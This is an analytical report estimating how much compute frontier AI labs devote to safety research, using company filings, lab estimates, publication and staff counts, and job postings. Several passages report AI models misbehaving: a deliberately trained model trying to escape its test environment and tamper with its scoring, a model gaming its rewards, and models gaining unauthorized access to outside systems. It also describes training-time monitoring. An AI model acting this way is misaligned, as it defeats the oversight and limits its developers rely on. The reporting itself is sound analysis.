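"Everything else" includes research and model development, free use of Claude, and the company's own use of its models. Internal use is especially hard to classify. If an employee has Claude write code for an interpretability experiment, an accountant could reasonably count the compute as either internal use or safety research.

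Two companies could split the same computing bill very differently and still publish identical accounts. The amounts in this table are invented, except for the total and the figure for paying customers.

| Billions of dollars, half a year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Free users | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Internal use | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Capability research | 5.7 | 3.1 |
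| Safety research | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| All compute | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 2% | 28% |

The $6.5 billion estimate is a minimum for all compute spending other than serving paying customers, so it also doesn't put a tight upper limit on safety research. If customers used less than 27 percent, the amount left for everything else was larger, and the only firm upper limit is what the company spent in total. But because at least $6.5 billion of compute was left for other purposes, customer demand can't explain a small safety budget. Only the company's choices about how to use that compute could explain it.

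The accounts put an upper limit on how much compute could have gone to safety research, but they don't show how much did, because they don't list safety research separately from capability research. Anthropic has said that safety research took 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and nothing in the accounts could confirm or contradict that.

Anthropic's bills can't show how much of its computing power goes to safety research. In a passage from its filing that Gan quotes, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible means interchangeable, so a chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run a safety experiment at night, and Anthropic pays the same rent for it.

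The phrase also matters for the argument about priorities, because if most chips can do most jobs, a lab that wants more safety research doesn't have to wait for special hardware. But the chips are probably less interchangeable than the phrase suggests. The same filing warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it could be left with leased infrastructure poorly suited to them. Epoch AI adds that a lab may not control the chips that cloud companies use to host its models, and so may be unable to move them to research. It estimates that those chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

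### Growth in dollars and growth in chips

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a safety program with a budget of $433 million a year would take about 1 percent of the company's compute spending.

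The fourfold rate is an average, and growth has varied from year to year. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose less than threefold from 2024 to 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. The company then spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Spending can also grow faster than computing power. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose from about 55 percent of revenue in the first half of the year to 58 percent in the third quarter. Rijo explains that about half of the quarter's compute, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long contracts for comparable compute.

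Suppose the short-term price was 50 percent higher than the price under a long contract, a figure invented for illustration. The $5.0 billion would then have bought what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract. Total spending was 2.2 times the quarterly average for the first half of the year, but if Anthropic bought all its earlier compute at the lower price, it would have received only 1.8 times as much computing power. Over longer periods, spending tends to understate growth in computing power, because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

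A stock listing would add to the budget. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending.

### OpenAI's unpublished accounts

OpenAI's paperwork for a stock listing is still confidential. In *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) wrote that OpenAI's listing was now expected in 2027.

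*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified it. The statement gave revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Half of the costs would be about $17 billion, near the $16.3 billion that press reports gave for OpenAI's cloud spending that year. The match may be partly luck, because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute. In any case, payments to Microsoft show who supplied the chips but not how OpenAI used them.

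The known splits differ in both quality and meaning.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Share not serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 75% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | About 60%; at least 62% on Gan's reading | Press reports; filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At least 73%, including free users | Filing |
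| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | 79% | Filing |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | Filing |

Anthropic's share appears to have risen between 2025 and 2026, but two limits of this kind can't prove it, because the true figure for 2025 could have been well above 62 percent.

### What a separate line for safety would add

MiniMax and Z.ai show that a company can publish a figure for R&D compute when it lists its shares. Neither figure separates out safety research, but a lab that tracks its computing jobs could report safety research as a separate line.

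An annual line for safety compute in a lab's accounts would cover the whole year, so the lab couldn't choose a flattering week. The compute lines would have to add up to the total compute bill, so the lab couldn't count the same chip-hour as safety research in one document and product development in another. Readers could also compare years if the lab kept the same definition of safety research or restated old figures when the definition changed. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, but present accounts can't show whether any lab comes near that.

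An auditor could check that the jobs ran, that they cost what the lab reported and that the lab applied its own definition consistently. But the auditor could do all this accurately and still confirm a misleading number if the definition were a poor one, for example if it counted every test of a new product as safety research. The auditor would also check only once a year if quarterly statements stayed unaudited. The Securities and Exchange Commission wouldn't make up for these limits, since it does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus.

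Publishing the cost of safety research could also create pressure to cut it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss, which Rijo puts at $567 million. Investors can't currently see how much the company spends on safety. If the accounts had shown safety spending of about the same size as the loss, some investors would have noticed that cutting it would remove the loss, while others might have bought the shares because of that spending.

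A dollar figure for safety computing would depend on which chips the lab assigned to safety research. Suppose a lab rents 100 identical chips, and safety researchers use 10 of them. If those 10 are on short-term contracts that cost 50 percent more than the rest, safety research uses 10 percent of the computing power but accounts for 14 percent of the bill. If they are on cheaper old contracts instead, its share of the bill falls below 10 percent. Reporting H100-equivalent hours beside the dollar amount would make the difference visible.

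## What labs report about their own compute

Anthropic's accounts do not separate safety research from other R&D, but in September 2026 the company published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, EconoTimes reported. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different safety percentage, for the compute used to monitor its models. Both companies can see their own records, which gives their figures an advantage over outside estimates, but each figure is narrower than its headline suggests.

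### Why Anthropic published the figure

The estimate was one of three measurements that Anthropic released on September 17. The other two were the share of its AI research that AI performs and how well people can oversee the AI agents working on its systems. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley describes the measurements as adding detail to Amodei's plan, and reports that Anthropic explained its methods in detail so that other labs could use them.

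A coordinated slowdown needs something that labs can limit and others can check. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed using compute for this in two ways, by reserving some of it for safety work and by limiting the share available to AI research agents. The company estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in the same July week. That share may overlap with the 6 percent, because a safety experiment run by an AI agent could count toward both.

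Anthropic expects its numbers to change if labs coordinate on pacing. The 6 percent figure therefore describes a lab competing without such an agreement, and the company did not present it as the right amount.

The figure is modest for a company that emphasizes safety so much, so Anthropic probably didn't use very broad definitions to reach it. But a low figure also helps Amodei argue that labs need an agreement before they can slow down.

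### What counts as safety work

A figure for safety's share of R&D compute should not include the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. Deciding which jobs within R&D count as safety research is harder, and neither EconoTimes nor Wheatley reports how Anthropic did it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes the company's response to several security incidents, gives examples of jobs that any method would have to sort.

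In one case, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) where it could get high scores by cheating, to see what it would become without the company's usual protections. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Nobody would sell this model, so the compute used to train it was clearly for safety research.

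Anthropic also uses automated monitors to review its training environments before and during training runs. In the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat and tasks that didn't work. Fixing these problems makes a model less likely to misbehave, but it also makes training more effective. Dean and Larsen's rule treats anything that improves capabilities as capability work, so this review would not count toward the safety share, though a lab with a looser rule could include it.

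In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards. The company went back to an earlier copy and changed the training environments. It gave up that compute to get a safer model, but the three days would appear in a log of its chip use as ordinary capability training, so they would be left out of the share of compute counted as safety research.

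The invented disclosure in Dean and Larsen shows how much a lab's reported safety share depends on how it categorizes its compute. In their example, a lab uses 64 percent of all its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and another 4 percent for safeguard classifiers. If all the other research is safety research, the safety share of R&D compute is 4 ÷ 68, or 6 percent, the same as Anthropic's. If the lab moves the classifiers into R&D and counts them as safety, the share rises to 8 ÷ 72, or 11 percent, without any change in how the lab uses its compute.

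"Safety work" is also broader than "safety research". If Anthropic included routine tests of new models or the monitoring of training runs, safety research received less than 6 percent. But research that helps safety received more if Anthropic counted all the mixed projects as capabilities work.

### One week in July

Safety's share can change from week to week without any change in a lab's priorities. It rises when a large training run ends and the lab uses the chips to serve customers for a while, and falls when the next run starts.

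Anthropic's year was unusually uneven. In April, it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month so it could rebuild the system behind them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

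The company then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests. On August 31, it described that pause as one of the past month's changes, so the measured week seems to fall between two disruptions. It could have been a normal week, or one in which capability researchers were catching up on delayed work.

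A single week also can't show a trend. Anthropic has been giving safety a higher priority within research if the share was 3 percent a year earlier, but a lower one if it was 12 percent. Measuring the share again by the same method would help more than making the first measurement more precise.

So far, the public has only Anthropic's word for the 6 percent figure. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would monitor measurements like this one with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

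METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed confidential information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If evaluators check the compute figures on similar terms, the public may learn whether they agree with Anthropic but not why.

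### The 6 percent in dollars

To convert the share into money, we need to know how much of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D and how much the company spends on compute overall. These figures are all inexact and come from different periods.

| Assumption | Value | Period | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D compute | 6% | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic's own estimate and categories |
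| R&D share of all compute, lower value | 60% | 2025 | Outside estimate from press reports |
| R&D share of all compute, higher value | 73% | First half of 2026 | Includes free users and internal use |
| Annual compute spending | $40 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four | Includes some other infrastructure |

The annual rate comes from Epoch AI's Josh You, who puts the quarter's spending at nearly $10 billion. The rest is multiplication:

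lower estimate: 6% × 60% = 3.6% of all compute, or $1.4 billion a year

higher estimate: 6% × 73% = 4.4% of all compute, or $1.8 billion a year

This calculation treats the July week as typical of a whole year and assumes that safety jobs run on chips of average cost. The reported share is also approximate. If the true share was anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, the range widens to between $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion. Actual R&D could also exceed the higher value used here, because that value started as a minimum for everything except serving paying customers.

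An estimate for the measured week alone depends on fewer assumptions, because the week fell in the same quarter as the spending figure. At $40 billion a year, Anthropic spends about $770 million a week on compute, and safety work would have used $28 million to $34 million of that.

Even the lower annual estimate is more than three times Anthropic's total compute spending in 2023. Safety researchers there probably have more computing power than an entire frontier lab had a few years ago. But safety work accounted for only about 6% of R&D compute spending that week.

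Anthropic's share is also close to an assumption in Gan's racing model, in which labs spend 5 percent of all their compute on safety research, though it appears to be slightly lower. It is much lower than the third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues recommended for safety and ethical use, but their recommendation covered whole budgets, including salaries, while Anthropic's figure covers only compute.

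### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In August 2026, ten months after dropping its profit cap, OpenAI estimated how much extra computing power it needed for a new system that had begun monitoring its most capable models during training and testing. The estimate was "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and OpenAI said the amount varied substantially between workloads.

When the system flags something, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects the team responsible to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. On August 7, it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

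"Inference" here means any running of a model to produce output, although the word usually refers to serving customers. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because models learn by attempting tasks. The 20 percent is therefore a fraction of the compute that the monitored models use to produce output, which excludes pretraining and the inference of less capable models.

We would need to know how much inference OpenAI monitors to express the overhead as a share of all its compute. Monitoring adds 3 percent to the total if monitored inference takes 15 percent of the company's compute, and 8 percent if it takes 40 percent. The overhead would reach 20 percent of all compute only if OpenAI monitored everything it ran.

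The number happens to match OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but the two have almost nothing in common, and neither is comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent.

| Figure | Compute used for | As a percentage of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Superintelligence alignment; all safety work in OpenAI's later reading | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI's monitoring overhead, 20% | Running monitors | The inference compute being monitored | Estimate from August 2026 |
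| Anthropic's estimate, 6% | Safety work | Anthropic's R&D compute | July 13 to 20, 2026 |

Compute for monitoring also changes with a lab's choices in ways that compute for safety research does not. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, it would need about twice as much compute for monitors, and the overhead would still be 20 percent. A lab that sped up its capabilities work could therefore truthfully report that it was using more compute for safety. If engineers designed a monitor that worked equally well with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10 percent, and the models would be no less safe. In safety research, more compute at least means more or larger experiments.

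The overhead is still a real expense. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it, and the chips that run monitors can't do other work at the same time. OpenAI accepted this expense when it had no profit cap, shortly after an embarrassing accident. That is some evidence that a lab will spend heavily on safeguards it needs to keep training, but it doesn't show whether the lab will spend as much on research with a distant or uncertain payoff.

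### Pausing training

OpenAI announced the monitoring together with a pause in some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) traces the pause to the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services that the company did not name. Constantin cites the results for Astra as a second reason.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its staff used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced this on August 18, while smaller training jobs and evaluations continued.

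Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources toward safety. "Resources" could mean staff, money or chips. When a lab stops a large run, it can use the chips for safety experiments, use them to serve customers, start other training jobs or leave them idle. Only the first option gives safety researchers more computing power, but serving customers or leaving the chips idle can also raise the safety share of R&D compute, because capability research has shrunk.

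OpenAI's capability research probably didn't shrink as much as the word "pause" implies. In a separate account of how AI is changing its research, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. This suggests that researchers stayed busy, but the count includes small experiments as well as large ones and doesn't separate safety from capabilities, so the compute used for training could still have fallen.

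Anthropic's case is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Constantin reported on August 19 that the company said it did not need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused riskier reinforcement learning, and said that most of this training had resumed but some environments still needed human review. It had also temporarily stopped outside organizations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models. Both statements can be true if the paused environments were a small part of its training. Without figures for the compute involved, outsiders can't tell which company gave up more.

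### How Anthropic rations its chips

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has given the fullest public description of how a lab divides its compute. He gave it in a podcast interview recorded around the release of Claude Opus 4.7. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* provides a machine transcript.

The interviewer asked how Anthropic divides its compute among model development, internal use and customers. Rao replied that there was "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that made it harder to serve customers. Rao gave a commercial reason for this minimum. Anthropic thinks the best models earn much higher returns, especially from businesses, so it treats developing them as a long-term investment. Rao did not say how high the minimum was.

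In allocation meetings, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the participants then discuss the return on investment. Rao called the process collaborative. Anthropic can revise the allocation at fairly short notice because it uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably. This account is better evidence than the anonymous ChinaTalk comment that research teams get fixed budgets in advance. Teams may still have budgets, but Anthropic's apparently don't stay fixed for long.

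Anthropic also sets aside compute for its employees to use its own models. According to Rao, that compute could earn the company billions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic is evidently willing to give up revenue for something it values more, so pressure from customers does not fully determine how much compute is left for safety research.

Rao's answer about the minimum did not mention safety. If safety research counts as model development, the minimum limits Anthropic's ability to shift compute from safety research to customers, but not to other model development. Suppose Anthropic reserved at least 50 units of compute for model development and safety research used 4 of them. The company could cut safety research to 1 unit and still meet its minimum.

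A discussion about returns also favors some kinds of safety research over others. A team that wants to stop Claude from cheating on coding tasks can point to customers who would notice the improvement, while a team studying whether a future model might deceive its developers has to cite a danger that may never affect the company's revenue. Anthropic's leaders may care a great deal about that danger and count reducing it as a return. The decision would then depend on their own judgment, since Rao described no rule that reserves compute for such work.

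### What one lab's figure means for the others

Anthropic is one of several labs with enormous amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The 6 percent applies to only one of those five, and there is no good way to extend it to the rest.

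Anthropic may not be typical. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and it published its share voluntarily. Labs with lower shares have less reason to publish theirs, so the first figures to appear could easily be higher than average. They might instead be lower than average if a lab with a higher share defines its categories more strictly, or withholds its figure because it thinks competitors could use it.

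Even if Google copied Anthropic's method exactly, it would still have to decide whether its R&D total includes AI research outside Google DeepMind. If DeepMind used 100 units of compute for research and its safety researchers used 6 of them, the safety share would be 6 percent. Adding 50 units of research from Google's other divisions would lower it to 4 percent.

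## Staff, publications and job postings as indirect signs

Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 is the only published figure for the share of a frontier lab's R&D compute that goes to safety. To judge the other labs, people look at research papers, safety staff, job advertisements and ratings by outside groups. These signs are useful only if they rise and fall with the compute that safety researchers get.

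### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates what share of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about safety. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, read each title and estimated the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to 1, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

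The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author found the decline at Anthropic very robust and concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. They also suggested a less worrying explanation for the decline, that Anthropic's product and capability teams had started to publish more.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts from 2021 to 2025 average about 17 a year. If half were about safety, chance alone would give a 90 percent range of roughly 30 to 70 percent for the safety share in an average year. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so its range would be about 16 to 84 percent. Fitting a curve narrows these ranges by using data from neighboring years. Even so, the author wrote when posting the study for discussion that the labs' 90 percent ranges overlapped or almost did, so the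 study can't reliably rank the labs.

Sorting by title adds errors that those ranges leave out. Anthropic has published safety work under titles that barely indicate the topic, such as "Activation Oracles". Rounding also discards information. If the model gives each of ten titles a 45 percent chance of being about safety, the best guess is that four or five are, but the study counts none.

Readers raised a more basic objection, that labs publish very little of the research that improves their frontier models. Suppose a lab finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of each. Safety is then half of its publications, though only a tenth of its projects. If the lab publishes only 2 capability projects the next year, safety's share of its publications rises to 80 percent even if its research hasn't changed. The author replied that successful capability work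 should become visible after about six months, but one critic answered that labs rarely share it at all. The critic's view is more plausible, since a method that improves a frontier model is valuable to competitors.

DeepMind's figure has the opposite problem because the lab publishes many scientific papers unrelated to its Gemini models, and each one lowers its safety share. Another reader pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carried more than a dozen safety posts that weren't on the main research page. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that blog over time, that could explain part of the apparent decline.

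The study's author recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the same exercise. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index counts technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability research and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out capability research, papers on hallucinations and the reports that accompany new models. The count extends a collection that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled up to July 2025.

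| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no such publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

At two of the labs, the number of safety papers and their share of the lab's publications moved in opposite directions. Anthropic published almost three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, but the study of titles found that their share fell. DeepMind published fewer safety papers, but their share rose slightly. Both results can be correct because the share also depends on how much other work a lab publishes.

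Neither measure follows compute closely. OpenAI's total compute at least tripled during 2025, but its safety publications fell from 12 to 9. It published the most safety work in 2024, the year it closed the Superalignment team and lost many of its safety researchers. Papers often appear months after the experiments, so a team can still be publishing after its budget has shrunk. Counts can also change because a lab publishes differently. OpenAI told the institute that it had started an alignment blog in December 2025 to share unfinished safety work sooner, which would raise some counts even if its researchers did no additional work.

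### Counting safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that everyone working on AI safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

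Olson called the count a rough estimate. According to Mentat, Olson did not explain the counting method or define a safety role in the column, although alignment research, testing models for weaknesses, policing users and writing policy are very different jobs. Without a definition, nobody can repeat the count next year to see whether the number has changed.

The total of 11,000 also includes people in sales, law and finance, who have little to do with how a lab divides its research compute. If only a third of the employees were researchers and engineers, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety would account for about 10 percent of technical staff. A lab's safety percentage can also fall without the lab losing any safety researchers. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its workforce within the year. That would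 almost halve its safety percentage if the safety teams stayed the same size.

The combined figure hides large differences between labs. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave a much lower count for OpenAI in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, while Olson's figure seems to cover a much wider group, so the difference probably doesn't mean that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in 19 months.

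### The departures of 2024

Kokotajlo's numbers imply that 14 of about 30 people, nearly half, had left OpenAI within months. Goldman named eight of them, including co-founder John Schulman. All eight left after Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, and said it was getting harder to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

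The named departures are easy to confirm, but the total comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier and acknowledged not knowing everyone's reasons for resigning. Some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work, so the loss was smaller than the closure of one team suggests.

A wave of departures can reduce safety compute because fewer people are left to run experiments, and because the team may lose senior members who can win arguments over chips, as Kahn's sources said happened when Sutskever stopped coming to work. But the compute available to each remaining researcher could go up or down. If 30 people share 3,000 chips and 14 of them leave, the other 16 have about 188 chips each instead of 100, unless managers take some of the chips away. Leike's complaint about struggling for compute is therefore more informative than the number of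 people who left, because it was directly about compute.

Researchers have also left Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier lab to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton had been on the team two weeks earlier, so this is informed testimony about priorities, but it doesn't include a budget and describes an industry-wide problem rather than one particular to Anthropic. People who leave a lab may keep working on safety, as Benton was about to do at the evaluator METR, though few outside organizations have anything like a lab's computing power.

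### What the labs told an outside rater

The Future of Life Institute has surveyed labs about their safety staff. It asks for the name and purpose of each technical safety team and the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, counting each person once. It also asks labs to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's rules, from longer-term research. This question is better than the one most outside headcounts address, but few labs have answered it.

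In July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the first of these surveys to include the question. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) responded to that survey. More labs took part in the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* and in the 2026 edition.

| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
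| Anthropic | No response to survey | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No response to survey | Left blank | Left blank |
| Meta | No response to survey | No response to survey | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | Four people | Left blank | No response to survey |
| Z.ai | Called it confidential | 20 to 30 people | More than 10 people |

The three labs with the most safety publications have never said how many safety staff they have, so withholding that number is not a sign that a lab has no safety program. Even labs with good records seem to see little benefit in publishing it.

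Z.ai's answers show how much a count of safety staff can depend on the names of teams. In December it listed its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together, but in July it listed only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. The company could have halved its safety staff, or it could have kept the same people and described them differently. At xAI, three of the four people divided their time between research and product fixes, and the fourth worked only on product safety.

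None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much compute a lab gives its own safety researchers. Seven outside experts grade the labs using public documents, news reports and survey answers, with no fixed weights for the indicators. In existential safety, the category closest to alignment research, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. That category combines published research with a lab's strategy, its monitoring of internal models and its support for outside researchers. Meta, with nine safety publications, and xAI, with none, both got an F. The grades can't be used to rank the labs by how much compute they spend on safety, though they may be reasonable judgments of how well prepared the labs are.

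The index does report some money for outside research. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. That is less than 0.05 percent of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. DeepMind's fund for safety research distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. These grants are far too small to indicate how the labs use their own chips.

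Raters can only score what companies disclose, and companies have been disclosing less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on another rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Computing resources were among the areas where disclosure had major gaps. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure.

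### What job postings add

Job postings are public and change daily, so they can reveal a shift in priorities sooner than papers or annual ratings. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the roles labs advertised in early March. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The share of sales and related roles had grown over the previous year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

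Those figures show where the companies wanted to add people, but they don't separate safety research from other research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe vacancies rather than current staff, and that one listing could lead to ten hires or none. A company that is hiring hundreds of salespeople could also be increasing the computing power it gives its safety researchers.

The number of safety vacancies is probably small as well. OpenAI's 21 openings related to designing its own chips made up 3 percent of its listings, so it had roughly 700 openings in all, about 50 of them in research. If 10 of those 50 were for safety research and the company filled 3 of them, safety's share of research vacancies would fall from 20 to 15 percent, even though the safety team had grown.

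Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, listed among the databases on its *Leading AI companies* page. An analyst could use the archive to reduce these problems by tracking each posting from its appearance to its removal and sorting postings by their full descriptions rather than their titles. This would still measure hiring plans. It would be most useful for finding a lasting change, such as a lab going a year without advertising alignment research roles while it continued to recruit other researchers.

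A safety job may also need hardly any compute. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting specialists in catastrophic harms, with salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s, to test its models before release. Axios reasonably treated the hiring as a sign that the company was putting money behind its beliefs. But at $1.95 per chip-hour, a salary of $275,000 would rent only about 16 H100-equivalents for a year, and Anthropic probably has more than a million.

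### From people to chips

A lab's safety share of R&D compute depends on both the number of safety researchers and how much compute each one uses:

safety share of compute = safety share of researchers × (compute per safety researcher ÷ compute per researcher across the lab)

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for R&D. Twenty of the researchers study the internal activity of its largest model and use 10,000 chips, or 10 percent of the compute. Another 150 test finished models, write threat assessments and read transcripts, and together they use 1,500 chips, or 1.5 percent. If the lab closed the small team and doubled the large one, its safety staff would rise from 170 to 300 while its safety compute fell by almost three quarters.

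Published numbers give a rough idea of how much compute each safety researcher can use. If Mentat's figures are right, Anthropic and DeepMind together had about 170 safety staff in March. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, the lower estimate of its safety compute, $1.4 billion a year, would come to more than $8 million per person a year. That is many times a typical salary, so a decision about chips can matter much more than a decision about hiring. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines two definitions of safety work and ignores anyone hired between March and July.

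Automation further weakens the connection between a team's size and its compute use. OpenAI's experiments per active researcher had reached a record high by August 2026, and as AI agents run more of these experiments, a team can use far more compute without hiring anyone.

### Changes that would still be informative

Very low numbers are the easiest to interpret. A team of three or four people could supervise a large automated research program, but such work would probably leave some trace in papers or job postings. xAI reported four safety staff in July 2025, had no qualifying safety publications by May 2026 and had stopped answering the survey. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. These signs make a large safety research program at xAI unlikely, even without a figure for its compute.

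For labs with established programs, changes within one lab are more informative than comparisons between labs, provided that every count uses the same definition. Tracking people rather than team names would help. If a lab closes an alignment team but its members keep publishing alignment research from other departments, the closure may have changed little. If most of them leave or start publishing on product features, the lab has probably reduced its alignment research.

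Several signs changing in the same direction are stronger evidence than a large change in one. A stricter publication policy would reduce papers but not job postings, and a general hiring freeze would reduce postings in every department. If the numbers of safety papers, postings and staff all fell in the same year while other research grew, that would be hard to explain without a change in priorities.

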